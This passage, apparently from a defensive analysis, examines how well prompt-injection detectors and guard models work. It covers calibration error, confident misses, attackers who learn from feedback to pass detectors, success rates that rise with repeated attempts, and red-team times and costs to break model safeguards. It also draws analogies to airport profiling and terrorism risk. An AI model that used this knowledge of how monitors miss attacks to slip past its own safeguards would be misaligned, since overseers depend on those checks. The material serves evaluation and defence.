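$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_{i \in b}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr|.$$

Suppose that $m$ of the $N$ inputs are attacks, each with a score of at most $\varepsilon$. Relabeling one of them as harmless, from 1 to 0, changes the inner sum of one bin by 1 and that bin's absolute value by at most 1. Relabeling all $m$ changes the total by at most $m$. Dividing by $N$ shows that the confident misses add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error. Severity over the same $m$ attacks is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ however large $N$ is.

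The bound on the pooled error does not depend on the low scores. It holds for any $m$ mistakes, and a tester can make $m/N$ as small as they like by adding harmless inputs.

Attacks made up 60 of the 838 inputs in the harmful-content set. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would therefore have a pooled error of 60/838, or about 0.072. The next table compares this useless detector with the real ones.

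| Attack set and detector | Pooled error | Pooled error if every score were zero | Attack-conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, ProtectAI-v2 | 0.188 | 0.072 | 0.759 |
| Harmful content, Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.907 |
| Harmful content, Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.982 |
| Task takeover, ProtectAI-v2 | 0.239 | 0.162 | 0.850 |
| Task takeover, Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.997 |
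| Task takeover, Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.995 |

Both Prompt-Guard-2 models have pooled errors close to those of a detector that scores every input zero. Biswas describes 0.062 as a figure that would pass a standard audit, and it is below the field's usual limit of 10 percent. The all-zero detector would pass too, but it would fail on the task-takeover set, where attacks are 16 percent of the inputs. The pooled error therefore depends mainly on the share of attacks the tester included. This supports the warning about pooled errors, but it also makes the contrast between 0.062 and 0.907 less surprising.

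The attack-conditional error has a weakness of its own, which is that a perfectly calibrated estimator can have a high one. If the score $s$ is calibrated, then among inputs with score $s$ a fraction $s$ are attacks, and the average score over attacks works out as $E[s^2]/E[s]$. The attack-conditional error is then

$$1 - \frac{E[s^2]}{E[s]},$$

which is zero only if every score is 0 or 1. A detector that gave all 838 documents a score of 60/838 would be exactly calibrated on this set, and its attack-conditional error would be 0.928, higher than the larger Prompt-Guard-2's. A high value shows that the detector fails to recognise attacks. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong as probabilities for the traffic as a whole. For a defender this may still be the more useful number, since an attacker's traffic consists entirely of attacks.

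### A larger detector, and whether the missed attacks work

To test whether a language model would catch injections that small classifiers miss, Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, whether each input contained an injection. The score was the probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than "no", and Biswas again set the threshold using the harmless direct prompts. This judge missed 31 percent of the direct injections, fewer than any of the three classifiers.

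It missed 80.5 percent of task takeovers. Yet its area under the ROC curve was 0.909, so it usually scored an attack higher than a harmless document. The threshold was too high because documents generally scored lower than prompts. The detector falsely flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless documents, a tenth of the intended rate. An operator with labelled documents could lower the threshold and catch more attacks, though the area alone doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A judge that follows instructions can also be manipulated by the text it reads. On a set of about 210 attacks, text aimed at the judge raised its miss rate from 71 to 81 percent.

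A missed attack does damage only if it works on the model behind the detector. Biswas ran the 210 hidden instructions against two small open models with no other defence, asking each to summarise the document. About 41 percent succeeded against one model and 43 percent against the other. The attacks the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

The two larger detectors missed 53 to 68 percent of the attacks that worked, and the smallest missed 97 or 98 percent. Their miss rates across all 210 attacks were similar, at 68, 56 and 95 percent. ProtectAI-v2 cut the attack success rate on the first model from 41 to 26 percent. These rates are for single attempts, and an attacker who can try more than once will do better.

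It is unclear how far the results generalize. The work is a single-author preprint, all the document attacks came from one benchmark, and each instruction was at the end of its document. Newer target models may also resist more of the attacks. But all three classifiers and a model of a different type missed a large share of the document attacks, and resetting the classifiers' thresholds didn't fix this.

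### Overconfident scores in larger guard models

Researchers had already noticed extreme scores in larger guard models. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that several, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4 percent for classifying prompts and 11.4 percent for responses.

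Their most quoted result is that WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9 percent under jailbreak attacks, even though its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 92.8 percent. On the definitions that Liu and colleagues give, most of that error comes from too little confidence, so it isn't evidence of confident misses. An F1 score of 92.8 percent is possible only if at most 13.4 percent of the answers are wrong, and overconfidence can't contribute more to the calibration error than the share of wrong answers. At least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from answers in which WildGuard was less confident than it should have been.

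A more direct measure is the overconfident error rate, the fraction of all test cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90 percent confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven benchmarks and found that some of the best classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, had noticeably higher rates than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. The rate includes confident false alarms as well as confident misses, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that attacks get through.

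The log loss in the same comparison reveals confident errors that an average gap can hide. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave the correct label. A guard that always answered 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 had a log loss of 1.69, more than twice as high, although its calibration error of 12.7 percent was middling among the guards compared. An attack with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum before averaging, but counts as a gap of at most 1 in the pooled calibration error, so a modest number of confident errors can produce a log loss this high.

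Guards that reason before answering can have even more extreme scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a reasoning guard that put nearly all its scores at 0 or 1. The paper's author compared it with his own guard, which answers in one step and has smoother scores. When the one-step guard referred the less confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate fell from 17.2 percent to 5.5 percent on the cases it kept.

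Biswas expects that sending uncertain cases to a reviewer will help least with the attacks where it is needed most, because an attack with a score near zero doesn't look uncertain. This is compatible with the benchmark result. Referral removed most of the errors there, and many of those errors were uncertain ones, but in the remaining 5.5 percent the guard was both wrong and relatively confident, which is the kind of input an attacker would want.

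### Why training pushes scores to zero and one

The training objective is part of the explanation. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two common training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from labelled examples and receives a penalty equal to the log loss. In reinforcement learning on correctness, the model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

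Suppose that inputs of a certain kind are unsafe 60 percent of the time, and the model answers "unsafe" with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

The expected correctness reward rises linearly with $p$, so it is highest at $p = 1$, which means full certainty in the more likely answer, even though that answer will be wrong 40 percent of the time. The expected log loss, $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$, is smallest at $p = 0.6$, the actual probability that the answer is right.

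The experiments fit this account. On a content-moderation dataset, Yaldiz and colleagues trained three models of different sizes with each method. Reinforcement learning gave slightly higher accuracy but larger calibration errors, 10.7 to 12.2 percent against 3.5 to 5.3 percent for supervised fine-tuning. On a second moderation dataset that the models had not trained on, the errors were 12.2 to 20.2 percent for reinforcement learning and 6.8 to 11.9 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

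Reasoning makes the problem worse. The model has usually written its conclusion before it gives a verdict, so the verdict only repeats it. The verdict's probability then measures how well the verdict follows from the preceding text, and is nearly always high. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the untrained models and found no supply of well-calibrated answers for reinforcement learning to favour. Running the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts may not recover much uncertainty either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, fresh reasoning changed only 2.5 percent of the guard's verdicts on text.

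Lek and colleagues blame a different feature of training. Most guards learn to predict a single verdict word, so they can rely on a few telling fragments and ignore the rest of the text. When the researchers revealed test prompts a little at a time, several guards jumped from a low score to near-certainty as soon as one suspicious phrase appeared. LLaDA-Guard instead compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". It had the lowest average calibration error of the 13 models, at 8.75 percent. This doesn't prove that its method caused the lower error, because the models also differ in training data and architecture.

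The two explanations seem to conflict, since the supervised models that Yaldiz and colleagues found to be well calibrated also learned to predict a single verdict. The amount of training may explain the difference, as Yaldiz and colleagues used only 500 examples. A large model that trains for longer may eventually classify every training example correctly, after which it can always reduce the log loss by making its scores more extreme. For example, moving the score of a known attack from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.01 to 0.001. Training doesn't penalise equally extreme scores on unfamiliar kinds of attack, because the training data doesn't include them.

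Changes to training can make the scores less extreme. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term to reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probability of the verdict. This reduced calibration error by up to 9 percentage points at about the same accuracy. But a detector with less extreme scores doesn't necessarily recognise more attacks.

### Thresholds and second opinions on new data

Choosing a threshold on real data avoids treating the scores as probabilities, but the threshold may not limit false alarms on new data. Xiao (2026) tested this in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* with a simple classifier that flags an agent's reply if it shares too much text with the documents the agent has read, as it might if the agent were passing on a planted instruction. Xiao set the threshold to keep false alarms below 2 percent on 192 harmless replies, then tested the classifier on another 192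 replies to the same kinds of request, but with new wording and differently formatted source documents. It raised 15 false alarms (8 percent) when one language model had written the replies and 69 (36 percent) when another had.

At the strict threshold, the detector also caught only 1 of the 19 replies that went on to influence two further agents, compared with 11 at the default threshold. Half of the harmless test replies involved quoting or reusing text on request, which such a detector easily mistakes for copying an attack, so the false-alarm rates don't apply to ordinary email. But the limit failed in the same way for Biswas's classifiers, which score attacks quite differently. The judge's false-alarm rate instead fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while it too missed most of the task takeovers, so an operator who watched only for excess false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

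Another possible remedy is a second model that estimates whether the guard's decision was right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) built such models for three guards that missed between 46 and 59 percent of harmful inputs. They trained each second model on 12 of 13 safety datasets and tested it on the one left out. The models' probabilities were poorly calibrated on the unseen datasets, with average errors between 0.206 and 0.354. The probabilities were more reliable for ranking decisions, as those with a higher estimated chance of being right tended to be right more often.

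An operator using the best of these rankings could accept between 37.5 and 52 percent of a guard's decisions while keeping errors among them to 15 percent. These figures are optimistic because Faulkner and colleagues found the cut-offs using the test data's labels, and an operator wouldn't have labels for new traffic. The payment service would also need an error rate far below 15 percent, since only 1 in 100,000 of its passed actions is harmful. Adding a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Faulkner and colleagues report that different second models often failed on the same cases.

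## What repeated attempts reveal to attackers and to testers

A detector's confident misses are little use to an attacker who doesn't know which inputs produce them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the harmful inputs an attacker can write is a confident miss. An attacker who sends a new input each time and never learns which ones pass will need about 100,000 attempts to get 100 through. With feedback, the first success takes about 1,000 attempts, and the attacker can then send the same input 99 more times. Most estimators give the same input the same score, so every copy passes. In this example, feedback cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 90.

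### A passenger profile that terrorists could test

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) analysed this problem in *Carnival Booth* for US airports, which had used the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) since 1999. CAPS compared each passenger's ticket purchases with a secret profile and flagged the passengers with the highest threat scores on each flight, along with a few others at random. Security staff then searched the flagged passengers or their bags more closely. Passengers could still tell when staff singled them out, so a terrorist group could put unarmed members on ordinary flights and see whom the system flagged.

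Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers closely. If it chooses those passengers entirely at random, each member of a terrorist group has an 8 percent chance of a close search, whatever the group has learned. If it chooses 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, a member who knows they don't fit the profile has only a 2 percent chance. Attackers can't use testing to avoid the random searches, which is one reason to audit a random share of the actions that a harm estimator lets through.

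The chance of arrest falls much less than the chance of a close search, because everyone still goes through ordinary screening. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed, without data, that a close search leads to an arrest 75 percent of the time and ordinary screening 25 percent of the time. If the profile flags an armed terrorist with probability $c$, the chance of arrest is

$$0.75\,(0.02 + c) + 0.25\,(0.98 - c) = 0.26 + 0.5c.$$

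Purely random selection catches 29 percent, so the profile does better only if $c$ is above 6 percent. If the profile never flags a member, $c$ is zero and the arrest rate is 26 percent, three points below random selection. Better ordinary screening would make a larger difference than either method of selection. If ordinary screening caught 40 percent of terrorists instead of 25 percent, the overall arrest rate with random selection would rise from 29 percent to 42.8 percent.

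One flight without a flag doesn't prove that a member will avoid a flag on the next, since the cut-off depends on who else is on board. Chakrabarti and Strauss used a simulation to find out how many test flights a group would need. The real threat scores were confidential, so they tried several bell-shaped distributions and simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of flights. Once the group required four flights without a flag before an attack, the profile did worse than random selection. At six, it no longer helped to identify terrorists at all. Making the profile more accurate hardly changed these results.

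But a profile still catches terrorists who don't test it. In one simulated distribution, terrorists average 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30, both with a standard deviation of 20. A cut-off that flags 6 percent of ordinary passengers then flags about 29 percent of terrorists who haven't tested the profile, and the formula gives an arrest rate of about 40 percent. With averages of 70 and 20, the arrest rate is about 67 percent. Even the less accurate profile would catch more terrorists than random selection unless about four in five had tested it thoroughly.

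Chakrabarti and Strauss concede that a profile may flag many people and shrink the pool of usable recruits, but they answer that a group needs only one member who gets through. This is convincing when a single success would be catastrophic. But an operator who loses a modest sum to each fraud might reasonably keep the profile to catch the fraudsters who never test it.

The argument also assumes that the group is patient and has varied members, and that an unarmed member risks nothing by flying. CAPS rated the passenger and not the luggage, so a member could learn from a harmless trip how it would treat them when armed. A harm estimator examines the action itself, so an attacker who wants to learn how it scores fraudulent invoices usually has to submit some, and the service may close the account. Attacks that look just like ordinary use are an exception. Someone who has hijacked a customer's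 account can send harmless payment requests to find out what passes, then send a fraudulent one of the same form. Attackers on an agent can also rewrite a failed message with almost no effort, while the terrorist group needs a new recruit after each failure.

### What each answer discloses

An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" can't tell which of two blocked inputs came closer to passing. With a score, the attacker can tell, and can build on the better one. For comparison, a lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. Someone who can see only whether it opens may have to try all of them, but if each dial clicks at the correct digit, 30 tries are enough. Real inputs don't divide as neatly as dials, and a score may save fewer attempts, but this saving is the main argument for withholding scores from users.

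A model's replies can also guide an attacker. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers at OpenAI used a language model as the attacker and measured the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded. They compared two attackers, one that could query the defending model and revise its attacks and one that made independent attempts. Both did better with more queries. For the same number of queries, the attacker that revised its attacks succeeded more often, and its advantage was largest when many queries were allowed.

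This kind of improvement is easier when results are unambiguous. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that a cyberattack either breaches a system or doesn't, so the attacker always knows whether a change helped. With about $36 of computing time, Wei's group raised an agent's success rate on hacking exercises by more than 40 percent, using fairly simple methods such as retries and revised prompts. This shows that learning from feedback can be cheap, but the experiment measured hacking skill rather than the ability to evade a harm estimator, so it doesn't give an evasion rate for any safeguard.

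A third party who plants text in a customer's email usually can't tell why a payment failed to arrive, but if one does arrive, they know the text got past both the estimator and the agent.

### The arithmetic of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

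In the running example, a group B request leaks a password 1 percent of the time. A single request will probably fail, but 100 requests have a 63 percent chance of at least one leak, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. For any small leak probability $q$ per request, reaching a 95 percent chance takes about $3/q$ requests.

Attackers who learn from failed attempts are more likely to succeed at least once. Suppose an attacker's success rate starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure. Over fifty attempts, the attacker has an 83 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 39 percent if the rate stayed at 1 percent.

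When attempts fail for a shared reason, repeating them helps less than the formula suggests. For example, if an attack always works on one agent in 100 and never on the others, its average success rate is 1 percent, but an attacker who tries it 300 times on one agent still has only a 1 percent chance of success. More generally, if success rates vary between targets, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of breaking a given target.

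Measured results mostly fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports success rates at several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat report on Claude Opus 4.6 give similar figures for those two earlier models. All the figures are for attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the rate per attempt.

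| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
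| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed agent tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Only the last two rows compare different models on the same test, and the conditions differed. Anthropic ran Opus 5 without additional safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested through its public interface, which may include some.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows that successes can cluster strongly. Opus 5 operated a graphical interface in 14 scenarios, with 200 attacks on each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. If the attempts had been independent, around nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The attacker succeeded about once in 13 attempts in that scenario, compared with about once in 185 over all scenarios. As with group B, the average doesn't reveal where an attacker would want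 to concentrate.

This clustering makes it hard to predict what an attacker will achieve with many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates this from a small number of attempts on each harmful request, using a scaling law with a parameter for how quickly risk grows. The paper finds that one attack method can be less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful after many, so single-attempt success rates may rank the threats in the wrong order.

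For Opus 4.5, the share of cases that the attacker hadn't yet broken fell from 66.4 percent after ten attempts to 37 percent after 100. If another tenfold increase in attempts cut that share by the same factor, an attacker would succeed in about 79 percent of cases after 1,000 attempts. No published measurement tests this rough extrapolation, and an attacker who learned along the way might do better.

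Operators can reduce an attacker's chances by closing accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62 percent, almost the same as with 100 unrestricted attempts. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account and on whether the operator notices that the same attacker controls all ten.

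Account bans don't stop someone who plants instructions on a public web page, because the attacker needs no account with the services that run the agents. Each agent that reads the page is a new target. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, a page that 100,000 agents read would compromise 200 of them on average. The average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but if all the agents ran the same model and shared the same weaknesses, the actual number could be far from 200 in either direction.

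### What a clean test record proves

Testers can use the same formula to interpret a test in which every attack failed. The minimum sample sizes for Learn Then Test came from this calculation, which testers can also solve for the success rate. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the 95 percent upper limit is the rate $p$ at which that had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

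After 3,000 tests without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the same equation gives an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95 percent confidence that 3,000 attempts have at most a 5 percent chance of any success, testers would need about 175,000 tests without a success, or 58 for each attempt the attacker can make.

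The calculation treats every test as independent, and many aren't. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded with its auto mode safeguards on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt would be 0.23 percent. But without the safeguards, the roughly 48 successful attempts came from only 11 scenarios, so attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario as one test is safer. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the upper limit is then 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten such attempts would succeed.

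Similar bounds exist for tests in which some attacks succeed. The simplest one in Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the observed rate, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. For 3,000 tests and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, the margin is 2.5 percentage points. That is 25 times the limit from the zero-failure rule, because the margin is the same whatever the observed rate. Like the zero-failure rule, this bound requires independent samples from the distribution that the operator wants to make a claim about. If testers draw their attacks from a public collection, the bound covers attackers who do the same.

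Such a bound may be a poor guide to how often other attackers succeed, as a case described in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) shows. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode against planted instructions. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If each scenario counts as one test, the 95 percent upper limit on the attack success rate is about 4 percent. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried his own targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. His result doesn't show that the firm made a mistake, because the firm's bound covers attacks like the ones in its scenarios, and Rehberger went looking for one that would work.

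Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. After 6,000 prompt-injection attempts failed in a public challenge, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he still wouldn't recommend deploying a system where such an attack could do irreversible damage. By the zero-failure rule, those failed attempts put the upper limit on the success rate of similar attempts at 0.05 percent. As Willison points out, they don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

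### What an adaptive red team adds

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An adaptive red team chooses its next attack based on earlier results, so it can find inputs that a random sample would almost never contain. Anthropic warns that a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It has stopped reporting one well-known benchmark because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the study described above, likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

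Apart from sampling error, a red team's success rate is a lower bound on what a stronger attacker can achieve. An attacker who can do everything the red team did could repeat its best attack, and might find a better one. A failed search doesn't set an upper bound, because an attack the team didn't try might have worked.

However, most attackers may do worse than the red team. In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The result is therefore a lower bound on the threat from attackers with at least the red team's skill and access, and may overestimate the threat from everyone else.

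The coding test of Opus 5 used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and it then made 200 attempts per scenario against the new one. It succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios when the model reasoned before acting. Anthropic then added probes, which check the material an agent reads for planted instructions and so do much the same job as a harm estimator. With the probes, Shade succeeded at least once in four scenarios, and its success rate per attempt fell from 0.56 to 0.18 percent. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 and its probes might do better than one who had trained on earlier versions.

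With only 40 scenarios, small differences may be due to chance. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, adding probes lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

Anthropic also tested whether malicious users could get past the safeguards that stop Opus 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Its own automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times, learned when the safeguards had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic describes its success rate as very low. Three outside groups also attacked the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, with an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to carry over easily to others. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 150 attempts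 at each task without completing any. By the zero-failure rule, the upper limit on its success rate for each task is 2 percent per attempt, but this limit applies only to that attacker.

Government testers often measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

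These times depend heavily on what the attacker wants. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of that red team estimates that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to companies' efforts to protect a few categories. The payment service could not assume that a model that resists requests about biological weapons for hours would resist invoice fraud for as long.

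Money is another way to measure an attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to break four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100 between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. An operator can compare such a figure with what an attacker stands to gain. But the figure covers only the methods the testers looked for, and an attacker who knows a cheaper one will pay less.

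Few developers have published attack success by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found these figures for prompt injection only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta reported how success grew with repeated attempts.

Gray Swan, an independent tester, publishes results for models from many developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the chance that planted instructions compromise a model within 15 attacks ranges from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia.

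The tracker's headline figure for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. On the chemical test, it is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a 1.4 percent chance per attempt would mean a 76 percent chance of at least one break in 100 attempts. The true figure is probably lower because breaks cluster, but iAfrica reports that these safeguards do weaken under sustained pressure.

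## Risk estimates that change what attackers do

Once attackers learn which inputs pass a safeguard, they change what they send, so the safeguard's scores alter the traffic they are supposed to describe. About fifteen years ago, terrorism risk analysts debated the same effect, asking whether anyone can estimate the probability of an attack the way engineers estimate the probability of a flood or a pump failure.

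After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic risk assessment, a method that grew out of work on nuclear reactor accidents. One version multiplies three numbers for each possible target:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}.$$

Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism has "no fundamental difference" from natural or engineered systems in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorism is different because terrorists do their own research before they act and may also learn the results of the defender's research.

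### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker gets hold of the ranking. He skips the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, skips the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the third. By using the ranking, he has made it wrong, since the top two attacks now have a probability of zero.

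A different attacker has no idea what will work, so he tries whatever the defender thinks is most likely to succeed. Any ranking then comes true because he follows it, and a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one. Experts could produce the same ranking for both attackers, but its accuracy would depend on how each attacker chooses what to try, which is not in the formula.

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who waits for a day when his chance of success is at least $p$. If the daily chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, an attacker with $p = 0.5$ waits an average of two days and succeeds 75 percent of the time, while one with $p = 0.9$ waits an average of ten days and succeeds 95 percent of the time. An analyst who averaged over all days would estimate the target's vulnerability at 50 percent, which is too low for both attackers.

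These cases are only counterexamples, and nobody has shown that real terrorists follow such rules. The first two also require the attacker to see the defender's analysis, which the defender could keep secret.

### An attacker who knows more than the defender

Secrecy doesn't help in the main example, where the attacker learns about the targets themselves. He can carry out attack A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60 percent chance. He cares only about succeeding. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

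A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect B. But suppose that he can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, and he then attacks B. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are

$$\text{protecting B alone:}\quad 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000,$$

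$$\text{protecting both:}\quad 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives, although the two targets have not changed. It is the better choice only if the attacker's research could change which target he picks. If he could learn only that B's chance was 40 or 80 percent and A's was 25 or 35 percent, he would choose B whatever he found, and protecting B alone would be right.

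A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can research faces several possible pairs of attack probabilities, with no evidence for choosing among them. Brown and Cox call these pairs an uncertainty set and recommend the minimax choice, which is the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set. They don't calculate the losses, but their numbers give the following expected deaths.

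| What the attacker can research | Probability of attack on A, B | Protect A | Protect B | Protect both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 0.4, 0.6 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both | 0.3, 0.42 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(Their summary sentence gives 1 as a possible probability for A, but their list gives 0, as in the table.) The minimax choice is to protect both targets. It results in 60,000 extra deaths if the attacker can't do any research, and prevents 198,000 if he can research both targets.

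The example doesn't support everything Brown and Cox conclude from it. They write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both options, because he may then find that neither would work and decide not to attack. He does attack less often, 72 percent of the time, but every attack succeeds. With no defence, the expected deaths are therefore 720,000, compared with 600,000 when he attacks without research.

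Past data can mislead a defender too. In another invented example, some attackers are elite and others ordinary, and only the attackers know who carried out each attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

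B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for either group, and looks safe in the bottom row only because the elite have hardly tried it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences pushed everyone towards B and each group kept its success rate there, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent. The operator of a harm estimator could make the same mistake with a kind of request that has rarely caused harm, if skilled attackers have hardly tried it so far.

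### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Ezell and Collins replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when assessing the probability of an attack, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would scale up to real terrorism risk analysis. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

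The point about counterexamples is logically correct, but it doesn't resolve the worry about scale. A case with two targets shows that the formula can fail, but not how often it fails, or that a minimax calculation would do better with thousands of targets and an uncertainty set that somebody has to specify.

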